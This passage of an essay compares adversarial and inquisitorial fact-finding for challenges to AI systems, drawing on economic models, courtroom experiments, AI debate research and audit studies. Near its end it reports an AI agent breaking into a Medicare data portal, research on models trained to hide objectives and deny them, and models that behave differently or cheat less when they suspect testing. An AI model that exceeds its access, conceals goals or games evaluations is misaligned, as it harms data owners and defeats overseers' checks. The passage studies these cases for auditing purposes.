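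A less informed judge may simply accept the 90% figure. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties helps if their interests are sufficiently opposed. Each side then wants to reveal what the other wants to hide, so even a naive judge can reach the decision that full information would support. Adding another interested party may not help if both want to hide the same fact, as a developer and a police department that has bought its program might. It also may not help if the opponent lacks the information, as when a defense lawyer has never seen the failed test.

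Later models differ on whether competition can also correct a biased jury. Botelho (2001), in *Strategic behavior at trial*, describes a 1996 model by Luke Froeb and Bruce Kobayashi in which a jury starts with a bias and naively treats each side's selected evidence as a random sample, yet still arrives at an accurate estimate. Farmer and Pecorino (2000) made the bias multiply the jury's estimate instead of adding to it, and found that the contest could make the bias worse. The result therefore depends on how bias affects jurors' estimates, which theory alone cannot settle and experiments are better placed to test.

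Botelho also questions whether parties would report only favorable evidence. A court that expects selective reporting can discount their evidence, so a challenger might gain credibility by reporting the tests that the system passed.

In other disputes, both sides have the same evidence and argue over what it means. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision Making*, modeled a court that must choose between two interpretations. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but gains its party more if it does. They found that the court's decisions are biased toward the party with the more extreme and less likely interpretation. The bias disappears as evidence accumulates or as the court gets better at telling which interpretation fits. A court that sees a handful of failures from a complicated AI system may lack both the evidence and the ability to tell which interpretation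 fits.

### The burden of proof

In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) compared an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who listens to two opposing parties. Shin found that listening to the parties was strictly better, even when the arbitrator was on average as well informed as they were. This is because the arbitrator could place the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, in a way that made even an inconclusive contest informative.

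A much cruder example than Shin's model shows how this can work. Suppose half of all programs are sound and half are flawed. If a program is sound, its developer can prove it 80% of the time. If it is flawed, the challenger can prove it 20% of the time. Each side stays silent when it has nothing helpful to show. Both are then silent on 20% of sound programs and 80% of flawed ones, so silence from both suggests a flaw. An arbitrator who rules against the developer in such cases misjudges 10% of all programs. Suppose instead that the arbitrator investigates alone, learns the truth half the time and otherwise guesses. That arbitrator misjudges 25%.

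The gain arises because one side is better able to prove its case than the other. If each could prove its case half the time, silence would give the arbitrator no clue about which side was right, and the error rate would be 25% again. Shin's 1996 version of the paper attributes the advantage to increasing returns, because each improvement in an interested party's information is worth more than the one before, which is not true of the arbitrator's own information.

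AI developers usually know far more about their systems than challengers do, so this reasoning would put the burden of proof on developers. The challenger's ability to prove flaws would then matter less. In the example, raising the challenger's chance of proving a flaw from 20% to 70% would not change the error rate, because the developer already loses whenever it fails to prove the program sound.

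That conclusion holds only if the developer's proof is conclusive, which it rarely is for AI. The developer of Abebe and colleagues' imaginary DNA program could prove its high average accuracy, and the program could still be wrong about the defendant's sample. A developer may also stay silent for a good reason, such as protecting a trade secret, so a fact-finder who always treats silence as a sign of a flaw will reject some sound systems.

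### Opinions and stakes

*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models a decision maker who relies on one adviser. Both want the decision to match the facts, but they start with different opinions about what the facts are. The adviser can work harder to improve the chance of finding evidence, and can then disclose or hide it but not falsify it. For example, a regulator might be deciding how tightly to restrict an AI system, with an adviser who thinks the system is more dangerous than the regulator does.

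Such an adviser has two extra reasons to search. First, the adviser expects the evidence to bring the regulator closer to the adviser's own opinion. Second, if the adviser reports nothing, the regulator will suspect that the adviser found reassuring evidence and hid it, and will restrict the system less.

The mathematics is simplest when everyone sees the test result. Let μ be the difference between the adviser's and the regulator's opinions, σ₀² the variance of each person's initial uncertainty, and σ₁² the variance of the test's error. The test shrinks the disagreement to (1 − ρ)μ, where ρ = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ₁²). The adviser's loss is the square of the gap between the decision and the truth. If both variances equal 1, the test cuts the variance of each person's uncertainty from 1 to 0.5, so an adviser who agrees with the regulator gains 0.5. If their opinions differ by 1, the test also cuts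 the squared disagreement from 1 to 0.25, so the adviser gains another 0.75. The total of 1.25 is two and a half times what an adviser who agrees would gain.

When only the adviser sees the result, one who disagrees with the decision maker still searches more but discloses less. An adviser who thinks the system is dangerous will hide moderately reassuring results but disclose very reassuring ones, because this adviser does not want heavy restrictions on a safe system. Che and Kartik show that a decision maker always does better with some adviser who disagrees than with one who fully agrees, because the extra effort from a small disagreement outweighs the loss from hidden evidence.

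This result applies less well to a challenger with a stake. Che and Kartik also considered an adviser who shares the decision maker's opinion of the facts but wants a different decision, as a rival laboratory or a guilty defendant might. This adviser doesn't expect the evidence to help its case on average. If everyone will see the result, the stake adds no reason to search. If the result is private, the adviser searches more to avoid suspicion, but also hides more of what it finds. In one numerical example, a small stake made the decision maker worse off, and only a large one made the adviser more useful than a neutral one.

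This is compatible with Dewatripont and Tirole's model, which describes a different kind of search. Their advocate looks for evidence that can only help, such as an input that makes the system fail. Che and Kartik's adviser runs a test that could help or hurt their case, such as a measurement of overall accuracy. A defendant has good reason to pay for a search for failures, but takes a risk by paying for a public accuracy study, because it might strengthen the prosecution's case. People who believe that a system is unsafe have a reason to support both. Che and Kartik use "zealot" for an adviser who already believes the conclusion they want others to reach, and find that zealots search more than skeptics, who doubt that the evidence will support what they want.

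The decision maker should also keep the power to decide. If the adviser in Che and Kartik's model could make the decision, the adviser would have nobody to persuade and would search less. A challenger with the power to ban an AI system would likewise have less need to find out whether it was unsafe.

*Essays in Strategic Information Provision* (2023), a dissertation from Charles University in Prague, reaches a different conclusion for a decision maker who already leans toward one option. That decision maker should delegate to an agent who leans less strongly, because someone more uncertain about the right choice gathers more information. A regulator inclined to approve a system might therefore learn more from an examiner who is unsure whether to approve it than from a committed opponent.

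### Extremes and averages

Kobayashi and Froeb's *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (2000) shows that a fact-finder who hears only each side's best evidence can learn at least as much as one who sees all of it. The paper compares an adversarial estimate, which uses only the most favorable piece of evidence from each party, with an inquisitorial estimate, which averages all the evidence.

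A simple version takes the midpoint of the two extremes. Suppose ten tests each give a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the fact-finder wants to estimate the true center, 0.5. The average of all ten has a variance of 1/120, while the midpoint of the highest and lowest has a variance of 1/264. The midpoint is more precise because the values have hard limits, and the highest and lowest results tend to fall close to them.

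A normal distribution, the bell curve, has no hard limits, and its extremes vary a great deal. For ten tests, each with a variance of 1, the average has a variance of 0.10 and the midpoint between the highest and lowest results has a variance of about 0.19, so the average is more precise. Kobayashi and Froeb conclude that neither procedure is better in every case.

The midpoint also works only if the two sides search about equally hard. Suppose test results follow a bell curve around a program's true error rate, and the developer runs 1,000 tests while the challenger can run only ten. On average, the developer's lowest result will be about 3.2 standard deviations below the true rate, and the challenger's highest will be about 1.5 above it. Their midpoint makes the program look better than it is by about 0.85 standard deviations. A fact-finder could correct for this if they knew how many tests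 each side had run, but not from the two chosen results alone.

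## Experiments comparing adversarial and inquisitorial fact-finding

Since the early 1970s, psychologists and economists have tested parts of these theories in the laboratory, with volunteers playing lawyers, witnesses and judges. Most of the experiments involve invented crimes, money disputes or school mathematics rather than software. But unlike a court, an experimenter can put the same case through both adversarial and inquisitorial procedures.

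### Buying facts

Defenders of adversarial procedure often say that partisan lawyers find more facts than neutral ones would. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested this on 104 first-year law students, who acted as attorneys in an invented criminal case. In the case, a man in a tavern knocked his friend to the floor and threw something at him, and the friend stabbed him with a piece of glass. The only issue was whether the stabbing was lawful self-defense.

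The students investigated by buying facts from the experimenters. They had five chances to buy, and paid in points that they believed would count toward their earnings. Each new fact cost more than the last, because real investigators tend to find the easy facts first. Half the students were partisans, whose pay depended partly on a verdict for their side. The other half were told to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible," and the verdict did not affect their pay. The experimenters told each student whether the opposing attorney was partisan or neutral, and set the share of facts favoring the student's side at 25%, 50% or 75%. The table gives the average number of facts bought.

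| Facts favoring the student's side | Neutral student, neutral opponent | Neutral student, partisan opponent | Partisan student, neutral opponent | Partisan student, partisan opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19.0 | 21.5 | 24.5 | 27.5 |
| 50% | 21.6 | 23.6 | 22.4 | 19.6 |
| 75% | 23.5 | 22.5 | 19.5 | 17.0 |

Partisans bought significantly more facts than neutral students only when 25% of the facts favored them, averaging 26 compared with about 20. Lind and colleagues suggest that neutral investigators stop when they feel sure about the case, whereas partisans who are losing need to keep going until they have enough favorable facts to hope for a win.

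Both advocates search in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, but in this experiment only the losing side made the extra effort. Challengers to an AI system often start out losing, because much of the early evidence about a system comes from its developer.

Diamond and Zeisel, who reviewed Thibaut and Walker's 1975 book about these experiments, doubted that real lawyers would behave like the students. Each student had only one case, whereas a public defender with dozens might respond to bad early evidence by seeking a plea bargain and spending the time on a client with better prospects. This objection seems strong for disputes about software, where even a first look at the evidence can require a paid expert. It applies less to defendants, who have only their own case, but they usually can't investigate it themselves.

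### What reached the judge

After buying facts, the students chose which ones to pass on. Lind and colleagues scored each selection from about 0 (the same mix as the facts the student had bought) to 1 (slanted as far as possible). Partisans averaged between 0.81 and 0.97 across conditions, so they passed on almost nothing unfavorable. Neutral students averaged between 0.01 and 0.15.

Partisans were slightly more candid when they faced another partisan, averaging about 0.85 instead of 0.95. Lind and colleagues thought that fierce competition might have led these partisans to misread some damaging facts as helpful. Diamond and Zeisel's more familiar explanation was that a lawyer who expects the other side to reveal a damaging fact may prefer to reveal it first. Defense attorneys do this when they ask their own clients about past convictions.

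The researchers then matched students into pairs to see what a judge would have received from both attorneys together.

| Pair | Share of the discovered facts favoring one side | Share of the presented facts favoring that side |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral attorneys | 50% | About 50% |
| Two neutral attorneys | 25% | About 25% |
| Two partisans | 50% | About 50% |
| Two partisans | 25% | About 36% |
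| One partisan and one neutral attorney | 25% for the partisan | About 33% |
| One partisan and one neutral attorney | 50% for the partisan | 60% |
| One partisan and one neutral attorney | 75% for the partisan | 88% |

Every kind of pair presented between 18 and 20 different facts on average, with no reliable difference among them, so two partisans did not give the judge more information overall. The balance of facts did change, because a losing partisan bought extra facts and presented the favorable ones.

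Whether that tilt helps depends on why the evidence was lopsided. Suppose the full evidence about a program is evenly balanced, but by chance only 25% of what the parties find favors the challenger. A judge who sees 36% is closer to the truth than one who sees 25%. But if 25% is the true share, the same tilt misleads the judge by 11 percentage points. Lind and colleagues therefore describe adversarial procedure as protecting against unrepresentative evidence but understating strong cases.

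The mixed pairs may be the most relevant to AI audits. A developer arguing for its own product alongside an auditor who reports the good and the bad resembles a partisan attorney paired with a neutral one. In the experiment, this arrangement always tilted the evidence toward the partisan, even when the partisan already had the stronger case. A regulator hearing from a developer and a neutral auditor could face the same tilt, and could reduce it by adding a challenger or by giving the developer's presentation less weight.

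In *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law*, Zywicki cites the 1973 experiment as evidence that adversarial procedure is especially good at uncovering private information and hard-to-find facts. The experiment only weakly supports the claim about private information, because the experimenters sold the facts to anyone who would pay, so no student was trying to get a fact out of an opponent who wanted to hide it.

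### Biased judges

An earlier experiment by the same three researchers, published in 1972, tested whether adversarial procedure protects against a judge who expects the defendant to be guilty. College students judged a similar tavern fight. Half first read a series of cases in which the violence had mostly been unlawful, which led them to expect the same here. All the students then heard 50 short statements of fact, 25 for the defendant and 25 against. In the adversarial version, one student at a table marked "prosecution" read the damaging facts and another at a table marked "defense" read the helpful ones. In the inquisitorial version, one person read all 50.

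The procedure made no significant difference to students without the induced bias. Among biased students, guilty verdicts were significantly more common when one person read everything. The gap was widest partway through, when the students had heard only the damaging facts. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that listeners expect an adversary to be one-sided and discount what they hear, but are less critical when they think the speaker is balanced. If so, people may read a report from a trusted AI auditor less critically than they would read the same findings from a developer or a challenger.

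The legal scholar Damaska, in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, accepted the experiment's result but denied that the experiment compared the two procedures. In a continental trial, the judge questions the witnesses, but both groups of judges in the experiment only listened, so the inquisitorial version left out the procedure's defining feature. The judges also received no evidence to assess. They heard statements that they were apparently supposed to take as true, which is closer to hearing closing arguments than witnesses.

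Damaska also pointed out that nobody had established whether the stabbing was lawful, so the students who followed their bias may have been right. A procedure that counteracts an expectation of guilt should reduce wrongful convictions, but it could increase wrongful acquittals by more. Similarly, if a study found that regulators were more skeptical of AI systems after hearing from challengers, nobody could say whether their decisions had improved without knowing which systems were flawed.

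To question witnesses well, an active judge must first read a file on the case. Damaska notes that this encourages the judge to form a theory early, which then affects both the questions and how the judge hears the answers. The experiment could not reveal this weakness. An auditor who starts with a developer's own safety report is in a similar position.

Diamond and Zeisel added that the experiments exaggerated the difference between the two systems, since continental trials also have opposing lawyers. The best arrangement might be an intermediate one that the experimenters did not test.

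Damaska proposed a better test. Researchers would film a staged crime, such as a fatal accident caused by a drunk driver, and list every fact a viewer could observe. People who had watched the film would then testify at two kinds of simulated trial. In one, the judge would question them. In the other, opposing lawyers would prepare, examine and cross-examine them before a silent judge. The researchers could then check each judge's findings against the list. Researchers could run an equivalent test for AI by planting known flaws in a system and counting how many each procedure revealed.

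### Coached witnesses

Damaska saw the preparation of witnesses as one of the dangers of adversarial procedure. A witness who senses what a lawyer hopes to hear may fill gaps in memory to match and later sincerely believe the result. *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence* (Sheppard and Vidmar, 1980) reports two studies that tested this with psychology students. The witnesses, 52 in one study and 51 in the other, watched a film of a fight. Another student, playing either an adversarial or a neutral lawyer, then interviewed each witness. A week after seeing the film, the witnesses testified about the fight.

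In both studies, witnesses interviewed by adversarial lawyers slanted their testimony toward the lawyer's client. The slant also changed how people who had not seen the film understood the facts and whom they held responsible. The slant depended on the lawyer's personality. Adversarial lawyers who scored low on Machiavellianism, a measure of willingness to manipulate others, often got testimony that hurt their own clients. Sheppard and Vidmar expected trained lawyers to be more persuasive than students, but noted that real courts may have safeguards that the simulation lacked.

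A lawyer cannot coach a program's logs in this way, but disputes about AI also depend on people's memories, such as a user's memory of what a chatbot advised or an engineer's memory of why a team skipped a test. A neutral interviewer who speaks to these witnesses before either side does could preserve a more reliable account.

### Who holds a clue

In 2000, Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and two co-authors published an experiment in which a referee had to decide disputes between a party who deserved to lose, called "Mr. Wrong", and an opponent called "Mr. Right". Mr. Wrong knew a fact that would discredit his case and wanted to hide it.

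Here the two procedures differed as Damaska thought they should. Under the adversarial rules, the parties controlled the development and presentation of the facts, and the referee stayed passive until the decision. Under the inquisitorial rules, the referee controlled the inquiry, and the parties were only interested witnesses.

The researchers also varied whether Mr. Right had a clue to the damaging fact or only Mr. Wrong knew anything about it. Which procedure worked better depended on whether Mr. Right had the clue.

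| What Mr. Right knew | Procedure that revealed the fact more often and led to more accurate decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the damaging fact | Inquisitorial |
| A clue to its content | Adversarial |

A plausible explanation is that a clue tells a party what to ask. Someone who suspects that an opponent has hidden a failed safety test can ask about the test and press the point if the answer is evasive. Under inquisitorial rules, the same person must rely on the referee to pursue the suspicion. Without a clue, a party has no specific question to press, so controlling the questioning helps much less. A referee who wants the truth and can question both sides then has the advantage.

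This matters for affected parties because some have a clue about what went wrong and others have none. A man matched by face recognition to an image from a bank he never visited knows the match is wrong. He may not know why, but he can ask how good the image was and what other matches the program returned. A defendant facing DNA software may know that the sample was a mixture from several people, and can ask how accurate the program is on such mixtures. A rejected job applicant often knows only that they didn't get an offer. A right to question the software company would probably achieve little for that applicant until someone revealed how the program scored people.

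Other people may also supply clues, such as a tip from a former employee, an incident that another customer reported, or a pattern that appears only when hundreds of rejected applicants compare their results. A regulator could easily create clues by requiring developers to publish the kinds of input on which their systems have failed. If the laboratory result holds in practice, this rule would make adversarial scrutiny more useful even if challengers got no further access to the system.

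Under the "particularized need" test in *Miles*, source code goes mainly to defendants who already have a clue to a problem with the program, though adversarial procedure served people in that position best in the experiment. Defendants without a clue may need a neutral expert with the power to question the developer, or earlier disclosure of the program's known failures.

The inquisitorial referee also had more power than most AI auditors, so the experiment is better evidence for an investigator with legal powers than for a cooperative audit.

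### When the fact stays hidden

Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, used the cases in which the damaging fact never came out to test Shin's claim that an arbitrator can learn from the parties' silence.

The referees did not reason this way. Those in adversarial proceedings were more inclined to divide the money equally between the parties. In the version Block and Parker published in 2004, inquisitorial referees also decided these cases more accurately, the opposite of what Shin's model predicts.

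An equal split can be far from the right answer, though it may feel fair when neither side has proved anything. A party that deserves all of a 100-dollar stake would lose 50 dollars under an equal split. The tendency toward moderate decisions fits Dewatripont and Tirole's model.

This gives less reason to expect that placing the burden of proof on AI developers will prevent secrecy by itself. A judge or regulator may not treat a developer's silence as a warning, and may compromise by, for example, allowing a limited release. If a written rule counted an unexplained refusal to disclose test results against the developer, less would depend on the fact-finder's intuition.

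### Experts who gain from misleading

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth*, studied whether people can learn from two experts when one of them wants to deceive. The participants, 324 university students, had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to a mathematics problem from a college entrance test. They gained 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. A control group worked alone. Everyone else first heard from two other participants, the "experts," who had seen the correct answer. One expert earned 50 cents for each listener who answered correctly, and the other earned 50 cents for each who answered incorrectly. The listeners knew this, but did not know which expert was which.

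In theory, the listeners should have ignored both experts, but they apparently assumed that two experts who agreed were telling the truth. This worked well because both experts lied about the same problem only twice in the basic contest. Hearing two true statements raised a listener's chance of answering correctly by 37 percentage points.

Boudreau and McCubbins then added rules similar to a courtroom's. In some rounds, experts paid a fine for lying. In others, the experimenters checked the statements, always or half the time, and replaced any lie with the correct answer. In another version, the experts exchanged reasons and the listeners read the transcript. The table compares experts' honesty with that in the basic contest, and listeners' accuracy with that of the control group.

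| Rule | Change in the chance that an expert told the truth | Change in the chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic contest | Baseline | +14 points, not clearly different from zero |
| $1 fine for lying | +41 points | +51 points |
| $15 fine for lying | +44 points | +56 points |
| Check half the time, no fine | No clear change | +23 points |
| Check half the time, $1 fine if caught | +41 points | +46 points |
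| Free exchange of reasons | No clear change | +44 points |

The contest did little on its own unless the experts happened to agree. Random checks made experts more honest only when those who were caught were fined. Small fines worked nearly as well as large ones, even though the dishonest expert could earn up to $5.50 by fooling everyone. An AI regulator might get more honest claims from both sides by rerunning a sample of their tests and imposing a modest penalty for false reports.

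The benefit of exchanging reasons is harder to explain by honesty. When reasons were allowed, the helpful expert always told the truth and the opponent always lied, so the listeners always heard contradictory answers. They still did much better than people working alone. Some probably recognized a correct explanation that they could not have produced by themselves in a minute. A challenger can give a judge a similarly recognizable reason by showing an input on which a program plainly fails. An argument over the right statistical model for a DNA mixture is much harder for a judge to check.

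The control group had no expert, so the experiment can't show that two opposed experts are better than one neutral expert. An honest expert who had seen the answer could have given it. The result is more useful for cases in which a fact-finder must hear from interested parties anyway and wants to know which rules will keep them honest.

### What the contest costs

The economist Gordon Tullock thought adversarial procedure was less accurate and more expensive than inquisitorial procedure. Zywicki quotes an example in which each party supplies 45% of the resources spent on a case and the government supplies 10%. The party that deserves to lose is trying to mislead the court, so only 55% of the resources go toward finding the truth. If an inquisitorial court supplies 90% and each party supplies 5%, 95% do.

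The example assumes that the facts are already available to the judge. Zywicki replies that someone has to find them, and that a judge who alone controls the investigation may stop too soon without anyone noticing. But Zywicki accepts that adversarial procedure costs more, and thinks its defenders should have to show that it is accurate enough to justify the expense, which they have not obviously done.

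A bidding game illustrates the cost. A patient sues a careless doctor for 100. Each side chooses how much to spend on evidence, the higher spender wins, and neither gets its money back. If both sides care only about their expected winnings, theory predicts that they will spend a combined 100 on average, the whole amount in dispute, and that the patient will win only half the time despite being in the right. If the judge also investigates, and this counts as an extra 30 of spending by the patient, the two sides' predicted spending falls to 70 and the patient's chance of winning rises to 54.5%.

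When volunteers play litigation games like this for money, giving the judge's evidence more weight reduces their spending and helps careful defendants win more often. The volunteers also settle fewer cases out of court, perhaps because trials cost them less. They tend to take more care not to cause harm, though this effect is not always statistically significant.

The cost matters more when one side can outspend the other, as a large AI company can in a dispute with a job applicant. A court-appointed expert could then give the side that is right a head start at no expense to that side, as the judge's investigation does in the game.

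### Whether people accept the result

Adversarial procedure may still be worth some extra cost if people are more willing to accept its decisions. Diamond and Zeisel describe an experiment from Thibaut and Walker's book in which volunteers were accused of business espionage in a simulated case. Both the accused and the observers preferred the adversarial trial. In another study, college students in the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred it to the alternatives, even though France and Germany use the inquisitorial system. But Diamond and Zeisel warn that students may be less willing than other adults to hand control of a dispute to an official.

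Sevier (2014), in *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff*, found that litigants' views of the truth and justice produced by adversarial procedure depended heavily on the outcome, while their views of inquisitorial procedure did not. An affected party who loses an adversarial challenge to an AI system may therefore doubt the finding.

### AI models as advocates

AI researchers have run a similar comparison with models in place of lawyers. In a "debate," two models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. In a "consultancy," one model argues for a single answer, which may be wrong. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. After a debate, model judges answered 76% correctly and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. In *On Scalable Oversight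 with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the consultant had to defend a randomly assigned answer. Debate's advantage over letting the judge answer alone was clearest when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and was mixed on other tasks. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues reported that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from one AI adviser. The 2024 experiments used models far weaker than today's, so their percentages are mainly of historical interest. A consultant assigned to defend a wrong answer is also unlike an honest auditor, so debate's advantage over consultancy is weak evidence that two advocates would beat a neutral examiner. Both debaters in the story experiments had read the same text, so the honest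 one had ample evidence to draw on. An affected party who has never seen a developer's internal tests would lack comparable evidence.

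## What challengers need to see and how their access is protected

The first step in any challenge is learning that an AI system played a part, which can take months even for a government. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI model that carries out tasks on its own) broke into a data portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agency learned of the break-in in September.

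Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released at a senator's request. The agent had been told to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on June 19, after failing to get non-public data from another government body, it hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs." OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10, 83 days after the break-in. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where it sat unnoticed for almost 36 hours. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologizes for the unauthorized access and for the company's response.

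Services Australia confirmed the weakness five days after the email arrived, so most of the delay came before anyone told it where to look. Unlike a rejected job applicant, it had its own servers and security staff, but it still depended on OpenAI to find and report the incident.

The email was also more useful than most notices. It described how the model got in, listed what it had read and offered supporting evidence. A line in an employer's privacy policy about "automated tools" gives an applicant almost no information. To start a challenge, the applicant would need to know at least the program's name and version, what part it played in the decision, and whom to ask for the records. The notice also has to arrive before the operator deletes those records.

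Public reporting of incidents can help people who never receive a notice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of California's governor, recommends systems for reporting harms that appear after an AI model's release. An applicant could learn from such a system that others had the same problem with the same program.

### Levels of access

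The flaws challengers can find in a system depend partly on what they can see. The table lists six kinds of access, which challengers may have in any combination.

| Access | What the challenger can do | Flaws it can reveal | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send inputs and read outputs | Wrong or unsafe answers, unequal treatment of similar people | Failures on inputs the challenger never tries |
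| Usage records | Read what the system did in real cases | Common failures, and the error in a particular person's case | Cases the operator did not record |
| Runnable copy | Run many tests in private on a fixed version | Rare failures, including those on the challenger's own kind of case | Often the cause |
| Source code or model weights | Read the program's instructions, or study and alter the model's internal numbers | Programming errors, undisclosed rules, hidden tendencies | How often a problem arises in real use |
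| Training data | Search the material the system learned from | Missing groups, wrong labels, material the developer had no right to use | How much any one item influenced the system |
| Internal documents | Read test results, complaints and emails | False claims of performance, flaws the company knew about | Flaws the company never noticed |

Giving the challenger a runnable copy, rather than only query access, shifts control of the test from the developer to the challenger. A developer that hosts the system can see every query, work out what the challenger suspects, and update the system before the hearing. With a copy of the version that made the disputed decision, the challenger can run tests without revealing its suspicions.

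Source code is less useful for modern AI models than it was for the software in Pickett's case. The code that runs a language model is fairly short, and the model's behavior comes mostly from its weights, billions of numbers set during training. An expert cannot read the weights line by line and needs tools and computing power to learn anything from them.

### Looking for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), from Anthropic, describes the best-known experiment on auditors' access to AI models. Developers often use a second model to score a language model's answers during training. The researchers taught a language model that such scorers had certain odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes. They trained it to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting those preferences, and not to admit to this goal.

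Four teams that did not know the goal then had three days to investigate. The three that could examine the weights and training data found the goal. The fourth, which could only send queries, did not.

This suggests that access matters a great deal, but only one team lacked the extra access, and it may have differed from the others in skill or luck. The experiment also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, because the three successful teams had both. The training data were unusually revealing because Marks and colleagues had planted the goal partly by adding documents that described the scorers' preferences. A team that found those documents was close to the answer. The data behind an ordinary flaw, such as a program's poor results for older patients, would rarely include a description of the flaw.

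An experimenter who plants ten flaws in a system knows that a team that finds seven of them has missed three. The experimenter can also check the team's other reports, which may be false alarms or real flaws that nobody planted. In an ordinary system, nobody knows how many flaws there are, so a team that reports none may have searched badly or may have examined a sound system. Researchers can estimate the total from the overlap between two teams' findings. If one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 10 are the same, the usual estimate is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. But this assumes that the teams search independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. If both teams find the same easy flaws, the estimate is too low.

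Later experiments used AI agents as the auditors, which makes many more trials possible, and found less benefit from seeing inside a model. In *AuditBench* (2026), an agent tried to identify behaviors that researchers had planted in models, such as flattery or deferring to users. The most successful tools only queried the model and read its answers, though in elaborate ways. Tools that used the model's internal activity did worse than the best of these but still helped on some models. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when researchers had planted the behavior through synthetic documents and then trained the model not to confess it, but the rate stayed at roughly 34% when the behavior had been planted through example conversations.

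*How to train your model organism* (2026) also reports that a tool's usefulness depends on the flaw. An auditing agent looked for biases that the researchers had planted in models for clinical use. Three tools for examining the models' internals helped the agent find racial bias, but one of them made it less successful at finding age bias. Queries tended to work better on models that put their bias into words more often (a correlation of 0.79).

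The training data, more than the weights, may have given the three teams in Marks and colleagues' study their advantage, which would make that study easier to reconcile with these results. If so, a challenger negotiating for access might do better to ask for a searchable copy of the training data than for the weights. The evidence is indirect, and AI auditors may use internal tools less skillfully than specialists do.

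None of these experiments varied the auditors' motives, which researchers could do by paying some teams only for what they find.

### How limited data distort an audit

Developers and public bodies often release data in reduced form to protect people's privacy or their own secrets. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, tested how this affects an audit's conclusions. They used records of about 26,000 people in Georgia to build a model that predicts whether people on parole will commit another crime, and about 220,000 survey records from New York to build one that predicts who has public health insurance. They then simulated auditors who checked the models for racial disparities using worse and worse data.

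An audit of a small sample could get the direction of a disparity wrong. The parole model was about 7 percentage points more likely to label Black people as future offenders than White people, but the audit found the opposite in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500. Such errors were very unlikely when the true disparity was large.

Auditors who have to feed people's records into the model themselves need every important input that the model uses. When the true disparity was large, leaving out inputs made it look smaller, and without the most important ones an auditor could miss it completely. Gaps in the records of the disadvantaged group also distorted the results. Zaccour and colleagues point out that auditors can see how many records they have and how many values are blank, but usually can't tell that a whole input is missing unless they know what the model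 uses. So a challenger who asks for data should also ask for the list of inputs, which may be in an internal document.

Synthetic data, which are artificial records with roughly the same statistical patterns as the real ones, were even worse. Some consultants recommend them for audits because they describe no real person. In the simulations they always understated a real disparity, and one method, PrivBayes, made every model look fair, however biased it was.

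Zaccour and colleagues also tested the simplest form of access, giving auditors only a table for each racial group that showed how often the model was right and wrong, with random noise added to protect individuals. With samples above about 5,000, the tables gave reliable results even under strong privacy protection. Such tables can be enough to support a legal claim. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used similar tables, without seeing the model or individual records, to examine the tax authority's program for detecting childcare benefit fraud. Its analysis later served in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination.

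Readers can use a table to answer only the question it was designed for. A Dutch parent could learn from it whether the program treated groups differently, but not why it flagged that parent. Whoever prepares the table also decides which groups to compare, and a developer may have reason to choose groups with only small differences between them.

Zaccour and colleagues simulated honest data holders who removed information at random or to protect privacy. A developer that wanted to hide a disparity could hide it more effectively by removing the inputs that revealed it. The errors they measured are therefore probably smaller than those that would occur in a dispute where one party prepares the data for its opponent.

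### Models that suspect a test

Even complete access to a model can mislead a challenger if the model behaves differently when tested. A DNA program cannot distinguish a sample from a court case from one in an expert's validation study, but advanced language models often speculate about whether they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in its tests of unreleased models, several of the properties that help people monitor them are weakening. In 96% of runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

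A model that suspects it is being tested will not necessarily behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six models they studied did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

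*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another experiment, in which two Anthropic models faced a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a sentence saying that the task measured agents' behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and called it very tentative.

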